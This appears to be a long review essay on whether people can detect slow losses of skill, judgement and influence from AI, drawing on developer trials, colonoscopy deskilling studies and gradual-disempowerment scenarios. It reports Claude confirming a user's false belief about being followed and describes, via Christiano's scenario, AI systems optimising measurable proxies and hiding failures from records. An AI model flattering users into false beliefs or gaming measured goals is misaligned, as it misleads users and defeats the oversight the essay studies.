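In early 2025, 16 experienced software developers misjudged how long tasks took, even though people should find it easiest to judge things they handle every day and can count. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the study, run by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR paid the developers $150 an hour to complete 246 tasks on open-source projects. The developers chose real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

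The developers and outside experts all expected AI to save time. The table converts their answers into minutes for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' prediction | 62 |
| Developers' expectation beforehand | 76 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The margin of error for the measured figure runs from 102 to 139 minutes, so AI very probably slowed these developers down. They reported that it sped them up, which is a miss. Their task was similar to judging a trend because they had to compare tasks from memory, but the tasks with and without AI came from the same few months.

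The measured figure also came from the developers, who noted how long they had spent on each task. Their notes showed a slowdown, but their overall impression was that AI had saved them time. A fisher's logbook and his memory of a typical catch can differ in the same way. The developers could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer, but not how AI would affect the time. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, where 1 would be perfect.

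The developers' estimate afterwards of how much time AI had saved them was close to what they had expected, so experience hardly changed their minds. AI may also have made the work feel easier. In screen recordings, developers who could use AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions to the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and doing nothing visible. Some said the work took less effort. Someone who judges time by effort would feel faster, though the trial did not test this explanation.

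### A belief that became more accurate

AI tools then improved quickly. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the original developers took 18% less time on tasks (margin of error from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). An original developer who believed throughout that AI saved them 20% of their time would have been badly wrong in the first trial and roughly right in the second, without noticing any change.

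METR thinks the true saving was larger, because the experiment lost many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others declined to take part. The lower pay of $50 an hour probably put some people off too.

Developers could tell to some extent where AI would help, even though those in the first trial had leaned strongly towards saying it made them faster. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially, compared with 6% on all tasks.

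In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, about a third of them academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

Survey respondents also looked back to March 2025, when the first trial was under way, and their median estimate for that month was 1.3 times as much value. The developers in the trial believed AI had saved them 20% of their time, which means working 1.25 times as fast, but their measured speed was about 0.84 times normal. The respondents' estimate is therefore closer to what the developers believed than to what the trial measured. The comparison is loose, because these were different people and value is not the same as speed. METR's staff reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew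 about the trial.

Some of this optimism is probably justified by now. In the second quarter of 2026, people at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that AI coding tools alone more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, although some colleagues disagree. The slowdown of early 2025 is a poor guide to the tools of late 2026.

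She could still overlook a burden that falls on someone else. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes automatic work records from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output. In a 2025 survey, most developers said AI boosted their work. They could have been right about their own output and still missed the extra work for the colleagues who reviewed it.

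### Doctors who could hardly have noticed

None of these studies tested whether developers could still work as well without AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested this for doctors who perform colonoscopies, in which they inspect the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. It came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

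In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% of 648 patients afterward, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study, called the results a surprise, according to Fortune (2025).

The researchers report no self-assessments, so we can't tell whether the doctors noticed anything, but they would have had little chance to. Each doctor performed an average of about 34 colonoscopies without AI in the second period. The doctor would have found adenomas in about ten of those patients at the old rate and about eight at the new rate. Chance alone moves such a count up or down by two or three. To be reasonably confident of a drop this large, a doctor would need about 420 colonoscopies without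 AI in each period. Doctors also don't experience a missed adenoma as a failure, because they think the bowel was clear.

AI may not have caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Different patients or busier doctors could have lowered the detection rate. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no data on how long doctors spent looking. Detection also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, as would be expected if those high rates were partly due to chance.

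The colonoscopies with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also less than the 28.4% before AI arrived, though the difference may be chance. Randomised trials have found that AI helps doctors detect adenomas. If it helped here too, the low rate suggests that something else had changed, such as the mix of patients. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that AI may have looked helpful in those trials partly because using it had made doctors worse at finding adenomas without it.

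In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), proposed that doctors might have moved their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. Replying to this and other letters, the Polish researchers said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

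*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such evidence. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the patients in whom the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

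| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Neither group's rate afterwards differed significantly from its rate before. However, the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss might therefore disappear once doctors have to look for themselves again.

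### Mistaking the tool's work for one's own

People who use AI every day mostly see the finished work, and they may judge their own skill by it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants solved logic puzzles without AI, then with the option of AI help, and then without it again. They performed better with AI than they did on their own afterwards. In the last stage, those who had asked for help correctly solved 3.42 items per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not.

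Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help, so AI did not necessarily cause this difference. The comparison also covers only participants' measured performance, not how they judged themselves. But it shows how people could miss a decline in their own ability, because anyone who judged her ability by her results with AI would have overrated herself.

To correct for this, she would have to remember which work was hers. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, asked 184 people to think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then write a sentence about each idea. Participants did each step either alone or with a chatbot. A week later, the researchers asked them where each idea and sentence had come from.

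People remembered sources worst when they had used AI for only one of the two steps, coming up with the idea or writing the sentence. If they had worked with AI on the idea but written the sentence alone, their odds of correctly identifying the idea's source were 95% lower than if they had done both alone. People also overestimated their accuracy, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. The experiment tested memory of a source, not of a change, so these errors are neither misses nor false alarms. Still, people who can't tell which of last week's ideas were their own will find it hard to judge whether their ideas are getting worse.

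People may also rely on AI more than they realise. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use AI for 33% of a set of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. For the easy versions, which included sums such as 27 + 56, they said 20% and the actual rate was 38%. Participants were stating a preference, not recalling past use, so the gap is not a failure of memory. But a person who thinks she saves AI for hard problems has little reason to worry about her mental arithmetic.

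*Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) describes interviews with junior software developers, most of whom said they learned less deeply with AI than by reading, searching and trial and error. One said that "sometimes it feels like, without AI, you wouldn't be doing so well". These trend judgements count against the idea that nobody would notice a loss. The interviewers had no tests of what the developers had learned, so the reports could be accurate or false alarms.

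### Conversations that users liked

Sycophantic AI, which agrees with users too readily, could weaken people's judgement while pleasing them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that might lead users to believe something false, adopt moral judgements that were not their own, or act against their own values. In some conversations, Claude confirmed a user's belief that government agents were following them. In others, it wrote messages to a romantic partner that the user seemed to send unchanged.

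Anthropic puts severe cases at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each type. Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and rare in those about software.

The researchers also analysed another sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted a moral judgement that was not theirs. But users who showed signs of having adopted false beliefs rated the conversations above average.

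A thumbs up rates one conversation, so it does not show whether users thought their judgement had changed. The rating may also be accurate, because the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, and many of these conversations may have helped. The low ratings for regretted actions are unsurprising, since the researchers identified those cases partly by signs of regret, such as users writing "it wasn't me" about messages that Claude had drafted.

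The users with false beliefs are the most likely to have missed AI's effect on them, because people who still believe something false don't know they have been misled. But the study's record is the judgement of an AI, a Claude model that rated each conversation on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings fell within one step of a human's, which is a loose standard with only four steps.

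Among the rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. People may have become more willing to discuss personal problems with Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. No user could have noticed this trend, because each sees only their own conversations.

### Which beliefs a record could check

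These studies asked people quite different things, and only the first developer trial clearly caught people missing a harmful effect.

| Study | What people judged | Kind of judgement | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Whether AI had saved them time | Comparison from memory | Miss |
| METR's survey | AI's benefit now and a year earlier | Present and memory | Probably too optimistic, but unmeasured |
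| Budzyń and colleagues | Nothing recorded | None | Impossible to score |
| Zindulka and colleagues | Which work they had done with AI | Memory of source | Overconfidence |
| *The efficiency-gain illusion* | How often they would use AI | Stated preference | Reliance underestimated |
| *Verification-Conditioned Use* | Whether learning had become shallower | Trend judgement | Impossible to score |
| Sharma and colleagues | How good a conversation was | Level rating | Possible misses about false beliefs |

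None of the studies found a false alarm, but hardly any could have. To find one, researchers would need people who say that AI has harmed them and a record showing that it has not. The Norwegian trial came close, since it found no clear change in the doctors' detection rates. If the researchers had asked the doctors whether they had got worse at spotting polyps, any who said yes might have been raising a false alarm. The same question in Poland could have revealed misses, where doctors had got worse without noticing.

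Beliefs about AI's wider effects are harder to check. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is making people worse at thinking is claiming both that thinking has got worse and that AI is the cause. She could be right about the decline but wrong about its cause. In the Polish study, researchers with detailed records of 1,443 patients still could not settle whether AI was the cause. Nobody can yet check a prediction that AI *will* make people worse at thinking.

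Thinking is the easiest of these subjects to check, because people can take the same test without AI in different years. Some records already cover enough years. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, a stronger pattern of practice associated with AI use went with slower growth in skill, but this was not the case among those linked to the teams for two major international competitions. Nobody asked the users whether they thought they were getting better or worse, but a researcher could compare such answers with this record.

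There are few good records of how AI affects people's learning. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the datasets on how people use AI contain millions of observations but do not measure learning, and the experiments that do measure it have at most about a thousand participants.

Researchers can only partly check the belief that AI is damaging relationships. They can measure how often people see their friends and for how long, but a friendship can get worse while those numbers stay the same. The numbers may also have been changing for other reasons before chatbots existed.

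Beliefs about losing control over one's life are the hardest to check, because a researcher has to know a person's values to say that her choices no longer reflect them. Sharma and colleagues admit that conversations rarely show these values. They also distinguish losing control from losing a skill. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS has lost a skill, but she still goes where she wants. Researchers could create a record by asking people now which decisions they want to keep making themselves, then checking in five years which of those decisions they have handed over.

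### How quickly AI becomes normal

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so almost every adult remembers life before chatbots. In the general population, generational amnesia about AI can therefore affect mainly children. A ten-year-old in 2026 was six when ChatGPT came out and has never written a school essay in a world without it. Her parents and teachers can tell her what that was like, and her school may still have pupils' essays from 2021.

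Within a profession, however, a new generation can arrive every few years, as it did among Pauly's fisheries scientists. A programmer who took her first job in 2024 remembers 2021 well, but she was not in the profession then and may never have worked in a team without AI. Doctors who train with AI from the start would also lack that earlier experience, and might accept a detection rate that their older colleagues would have found low.

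Personal amnesia could begin even sooner. In the study of American weather posts, people's sense of normal temperatures reflected the previous two to eight years, and chatbots have been in wide use for four. Some developers in METR's second experiment had already adjusted to working with AI. One compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. This developer's sense of a reasonable amount of effort had changed, but this was not amnesia, because the developer still remembered the old way of working.

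Someone who starts using AI for all her work no longer finds out how well she can do it alone. If she assumes her ability hasn't changed since she last worked without AI, she will miss any decline.

A fast loss is easier to notice in some ways. If a skill fades over three years rather than thirty, the same person sees both the beginning and the end. She can also compare herself with colleagues who don't use AI, as herders on the Qinghai-Tibetan Plateau could compare a bare slope with a healthy one nearby. But that comparison is getting harder. When developers refused to do some tasks without AI, METR lost part of the baseline it needed to measure AI's effect.

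Improvements in AI can also hide a loss of skill. Suppose a programmer could complete 100 tasks a year without AI and 125 with it. Over the next three years, her own ability falls by 5% a year, while the tools improve until she can complete twice as many tasks with AI as without it.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 125 |
| Three years later | 86 | 171 |

If someone asks a person who uses AI whether she gets more done than she used to, she will correctly say yes. But she will only learn that she has lost 14% of her own ability if she has to work without AI.

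## Is human judgement useless for detecting slow losses from AI?

A programmer can test her own ability by working without AI for a week. Finding out whether people in general had lost influence over their economy and government would be much harder, because nobody can run the same test on a whole society. Two well-known scenarios describe this kind of loss.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like* that machine learning favours goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to help them live well. As AI gets better at pursuing measurable goals, the results diverge from what people want, and people's own reasoning about what they want has less effect on what happens. Christiano thinks there may be no single point at which everyone agrees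 that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will get richer for a while. But he expects many people to have "a vague sense that something has gone wrong". They might push for reform without knowing what to aim at.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, that reason weakens. The paper argues that people would "not necessarily" notice and coordinate to stop this, but most of its explanation is about why they might fail to stop it. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on influencing governments and public opinion. People might fail to notice because economic growth could hide their loss of influence. They may also not realise how much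 they gain from being needed, because they have never lived in a society that didn't need them. This differs from shifting baseline syndrome, in which people lose sight of an earlier state.

Both scenarios allow for people noticing something. Research on shifting baselines and declinism seems to support a bleaker argument:

1. People absorb a real but slow loss into what seems normal.
2. People report decline whether or not it is real.
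3. So neither calm nor complaint is evidence of whether a loss is happening.
4. Nothing else is available.
5. So nobody can detect a slow loss caused by AI.

The argument that human judgement is useless works only if its premises hold almost without exception. If people get used to only some losses, or complain even slightly more often when a loss is real, their judgement still provides some information about decline.

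### Do people absorb the loss?

Cancer specialists at a North American hospital system began to worry about their skills after getting an AI tool, even though the usual measures of their work were improving. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) describes a year-long study of 42 staff, based on interviews, workshops and think-aloud sessions. The tool drafts radiation plans, which staff check and adjust. Planning became 15% faster, the plans improved, and staff reported more confidence. But after a few months one specialist said, "My intuition is rusting", and admitted to approving plans too quickly.

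These specialists had not simply accepted the new way of working as normal. But interviews only find losses that somebody has noticed, so the study can't show how many went unnoticed. The researchers also didn't test how well staff could plan without the tool before and after it arrived, so some of the worries may have been false alarms. The remark about approving plans too quickly would be the easiest to check, if the software recorded how long each approval took.

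A loss may be harder to notice in a profession with no firm standard. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that AI development lacks one, and that "industry practice becomes the baseline" instead. Commercial pressure then shifts the burden of proof onto whoever argues for caution. An engineer who joins the industry today may take its current safety practices as normal, much as the fisheries scientists Pauly described took the fish stocks of their early careers as normal.

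Some critics of the scenarios think people will notice in time. The 2025 essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a gradual danger gives people time to understand it, and that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly while others copy those who are flourishing. The flourishing people would then serve as a baseline, like the herders' healthy slope, but only while some people remain unharmed and the harm is easy to see. The essay also describes how this could fail. People might come to prefer AI products that play down the danger, and might see warnings as attacks on their status, so most of them wouldn't want to hear the evidence.

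Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios portray a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to organise and resist, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machinery in 1811–12, and as American screenwriters did more recently when they demanded rules on the use of AI. But he also argues that people respond more to their interpretation of AI than to its actual effects. For example, he thinks whom the public blames for a company's layoffs matters more than whether AI caused them. Jedlička therefore gives good reason to doubt that people will stay passive, but little reason to expect them to identify harms correctly. They might mobilise against a harm that isn't happening and overlook a real one.

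### AI models that only seemed to get worse

Users often complain that AI assistants are getting worse. Sometimes they may be right, since a company can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. But *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that people also judge unchanged models more harshly over time.

Chen and colleagues analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request and see answers from two anonymous AI models. Visitors then pick the better answer, call it a tie, or say that both are bad, and learn the models' names only afterwards. The analysis kept only votes on models whose versions were fixed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of models rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points a month. For the fourteen pairs that were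 often compared in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it increased in every pair.

Visitors became harsher over time, and people who arrived in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than people who had arrived in 2023. Harder requests don't seem to explain the trend, since it remained when the researchers accounted for the language, content and difficulty of the requests. But they couldn't read the requests themselves, so they may have missed some changes. They also identified visitors by network address, which several people may share.

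Anyone who used these votes to measure the models' quality would have wrongly concluded that the models had got worse. The voters themselves didn't say so, because nobody asked them. They were also consistent when comparing two answers side by side. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

The rising standard also hid a large improvement. Across the whole site, including new models, "both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Yet Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from the later month would score 78% against a typical one from the earlier month, where 50% would mean they were equally good. Inferring from flat ratings that nothing had changed, as Mastroianni and Gilbert do, would have been badly wrong here, although these voters were judging overall quality rather than particular acts.

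Here standards rose because AI was improving, which is the reverse of shifting baseline syndrome, but both could happen to the same person. She might come to expect more of her AI tools and less of her own unaided work, and so complain about the tools even though they have improved, while accepting the decline in her own work.

People can become more critical of something that has not changed. But they do not always report decline, since most of the mistakes Harbin's residents made about their river were optimistic.

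### What a complaint is worth

Complaints are useless as evidence only if people complain exactly as often when nothing is wrong as when something is. Suppose the director of a hospital department thinks there is a 30% chance that her staff have lost skill since AI arrived. If general complaints, such as "nobody can do this job properly any more", arise in 80% of departments that have lost skill and 70% of those that have not, hearing them should raise her estimate to about 33%.

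Out of 1,000 such departments, 300 have lost skill, and 240 of these have complaints. Of the other 700, 490 have complaints. So 240 of the 730 departments with complaints, or 33%, have lost skill. Hearing complaints should raise the director's estimate only from 30% to 33%.

She could ask a more specific question, such as "In the past month, did you need AI for a plan that you could have made alone a year ago?" Suppose most staff answer yes in 60% of departments that have lost skill and 20% of the others. Then most staff would answer yes in 180 of the 300 departments with a loss and 140 of the 700 without one. If most of her staff say yes, the chance that her department has lost skill is 180 out of 320, or 56%.

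The strength of such evidence is measured by its likelihood ratio, the share of real cases in which it appears divided by the share of other cases in which it does. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The director starts at odds of 3 to 7, and a "yes" with a ratio of 3 raises them to 9 to 7, or 56%.

| What the director hears | Where skill fell | Where it did not | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a real loss |
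|---|---|---|---|---|
| General complaints | 80% | 70% | 1.14 | 33% |
| No general complaints | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 22% |
| Most staff answer yes to the specific question | 60% | 20% | 3 | 56% |
| Most staff answer no | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 18% |

The director therefore learns more from an absence of general complaints than from their presence, just as Bill's rare reports of no decline are more informative than his usual reports of decline.

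Weak evidence can also add up. About eight independent pieces with a likelihood ratio of 1.14 are together as strong as one with a ratio of 3. But complaints are rarely independent. If a thousand people have read the same article about AI making workers lazy, their complaints may be little stronger as evidence than a single complaint.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows the real percentages for AI. The Black Forest researchers could check people's answers against official estimates, but the director has no such estimates, so she can't tell whether to give a complaint from her staff a ratio of 1.14 or 3. To find out, someone would have to measure skill directly in many departments and also ask the staff about it.

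### What can replace memory

The developer trial and the colonoscopy studies measured performance without relying on people's memories of how good they used to be. So for skills, at least, we don't have to depend on impressions. There are several such methods, and each would miss some kinds of loss.

The simplest method is to repeat the same question about a specific act. Researchers could ask people every year how many times in the past week they had rejected an AI's recommendation. If the answer depends on a person's standards, researchers also need something fixed to compare it with. Chen and colleagues used votes on other, unchanged models to estimate how much harsher voters became each month, then subtracted this from the votes on each model. After this correction, the average rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

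A school could do something similar with old essays. Suppose teachers gave pupils' essays an average of 6 out of 10 in both 2021 and 2026. The 2026 teachers also mark some of the 2021 essays, undated and mixed in with the new ones, and give them an average of 7. Pupils' writing has therefore got worse by one point on the 2026 standard, although the average mark stayed the same. This method works only for things that people can store and judge again later, so it wouldn't work for friendships.

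With dated logs, people don't have to remember how often something happened. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision AI handles. But these numbers can be ambiguous. Suppose doctors used to override 80 of every 1,000 recommendations and now override 20, and every override corrects a real mistake. The drop could mean that the AI's mistakes have fallen from 100 to 25 and doctors still catch 80% of them, or that the AI still makes 100 mistakes and doctors now catch only 20%.

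*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) therefore proposes measuring whether people accept and reject AI recommendations appropriately, and counting unnecessary overrides as errors. This measurement requires cases where someone knows the right answer.

Conversation logs also leave out whatever happens outside the conversation. In about 0.05% of the conversations with Claude that they examined, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had adopted a false belief. They think this and their other estimates of actual harm are probably too low, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

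Where no log exists, researchers can ask people when they last did something. Daw suggests asking when people last saw a species. Similar questions about AI would be "When did you last write a report without AI?" or "When did an official last change a decision because you objected?" People may get the date wrong, but they can often check it against files or letters. Daw also suggests asking fishers separately about good, poor and normal catches. Asking about good, poor and normal days at work could similarly keep people from judging a whole year by one memorable day. Daw says these questions might reduce bias but doesn't present them as proven methods. Questions about dates would miss a decline in quality, because someone who still writes reports alone, but writes them worse, would give a recent date.

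Tests of skill without AI would detect that decline. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) proposes following two similar groups of people, one with AI and one without, and regularly testing both without it. But such tests cover only the skills someone thought to include. They also measure what people can do, not whether it makes any difference, so an official might pass every test even if nobody acts on her advice.

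Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, try to measure influence itself, which they say has no widely accepted metrics. They look at which groups can settle a decision if their members agree, how small those groups can be, and who belongs to them. In a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three can settle a decision. If the committee gives votes to two AI systems, a majority becomes four out of seven. Only five of the 35 possible groups of four consist entirely of people.

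This measure could miss a loss of influence that happens before the vote. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control, in which AI decides which options people see. All five committee members could still be human but choose only from a list drawn up by an AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* suggests asking the people who sign off on a recommendation to name its main grounds, then comparing their answers with records of how the recommendation was made. The committee could also have people draw up some of the lists without AI to see which options the AI had left out.

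Comparing AI users with non-users can show whether AI caused a change, unless AI harms both groups. *AI and Collective Knowledge* (MIT Stone Center, 2026) describes a theoretical model in which people who get good answers from AI put less effort into learning. This shrinks the stock of shared knowledge that everyone draws on. In the model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefit of very accurate AI.

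Suppose this loss lowers everyone's test scores from 100 to 80, while AI adds 10 points for those who use it. Users would score 90 and non-users 80. A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that AI had raised scores by 10 points, even though both groups scored lower than before. She could detect the loss only by comparing whole communities that had adopted AI to different degrees, or by using records from before AI arrived.

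Researchers can still find such records for the first years of chatbots in old exam results and work files. To track later changes, they have to start keeping records now. Kulveit and colleagues propose many measures, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how complex laws are. The website *Tracking AI Influence* already collects such indicators. But the baseline of any series that begins in 2026 will already include four years of widespread chatbot use, just as the baseline in the conservation plan for the Dogger Bank included two centuries of loss.

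Kulveit and colleagues admit that people often lack an external reference point for judging whether a society serves them. A rise in the share of laws drafted by AI would not show whether the laws had got better or worse for the people living under them. The problem may be most urgent in the armed forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people could lose control so subtly that nobody notices until they have already given up their authority. It suggests that long-term studies might reveal the loss earlier, but adds that researchers still need to define clearly what they are looking for.

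### When people lose control of the records

Records are useful only if people can trust whoever keeps them, and in Christiano's scenario they eventually can't. He describes police forces that aim to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. At first they do this by preventing crime, but eventually by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Similarly, lawmakers could make their laws look successful by making it harder for people to see the remaining problems, and in both cases the official figures would keep improving.

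In that world, the public's vague sense that something has gone wrong would be more accurate than the records. People would need to use their impressions to question the records, the reverse of what researchers normally do. Suppose the landowner in Eastmere began paying the warden a bonus for every pair of lapwings, and the count in the notebook doubled. A villager who hadn't heard a lapwing for three springs would have good reason to walk the fields and count for herself.

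Slow losses would be easier to detect if several organisations with different interests kept separate records, nobody was rewarded for good figures, and people kept dated copies that nobody could alter. These safeguards would help little if AI systems both kept and checked all the records, because agreement between the records would then be weak evidence. The argument that nobody can detect the loss might then be close to true. It is much weaker today, while people can still test doctors and programmers without AI and compare the results with older records.

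### Explaining away every answer

People can cite good research on these two biases to defend their view of AI whether or not anyone complains. Someone convinced that AI is eroding human influence can treat complaints as confirmation and attribute their absence to shifting baselines, while a sceptic can dismiss complaints as declinism and treat their absence as confirmation.

The hospital director's figures show that if complaints count in favour of a loss, silence has to count against it, though not necessarily by the same amount. There is a 73% chance that she will hear general complaints from her staff, which would raise her estimate to 33%, and a 27% chance that she won't, which would lower it to 22%. The average of the two, weighted by those chances, is the 30% she started with. Someone whose estimate would rise either way should have started with a higher one.

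People can easily make the mistake of treating both ease and unease as signs of a loss. Boudreaux says that losing influence to AI "might not even feel like a loss" and could feel like a relief, and that he sometimes treats convenience as a warning sign. He may be right, but people who count both feelings as signs of a loss can't use them to tell whether one is happening.

The two sides could prevent this by writing down in advance which results would count against them. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* does something similar for theories of how people lose skills. Ordinary theories predict that people's performance without AI declines at a roughly steady rate as they delegate more, while the paper's own theory predicts that returning to unaided work becomes disproportionately harder. Regular tests could show which prediction is right.

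If the dispute is about whether people can detect a loss, the agreement would also have to cover whether they report one. Suppose a hospital and its critics agree in January 2027 to test doctors on medical scans without AI every six months for three years, with enough scans to detect a drop of 5 percentage points in accuracy. They will count a drop of 5 points or more as a loss and a drop of less than 2 points as no loss, and will leave the question open for anything in between. At each test, the doctors also say whether they think they have got worse.

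The test doesn't depend on what anyone considers normal, so if the scores hold up and the doctors are calm, the critics can't blame the calm on shifting baselines. The hospital also can't dismiss the doctors' complaints as declinism if the scores fall. The critics might still say that the real loss was in a skill the scans didn't test, but they would then have to name that skill and agree on a test for it, rather than count the first result in their favour. To settle whether AI caused a fall, the two sides would also need to compare these doctors with similar ones who had worked without it.

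An agreement can cover only harms that someone has thought of, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that people may be unable to recognise some harms in advance. Vague complaints are still useful because they can suggest what to test next. In the cancer study, staff concerns led the researchers to add a feature showing which colleagues had made earlier treatment decisions, and why. The standard measures would not have prompted this, because they were all improving.

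If many hospitals ran such tests, they would also learn how often doctors complain both where skill has fallen and where it has not. The director could then replace her invented percentages with real ones and work out how much her own staff's complaints should worry her.
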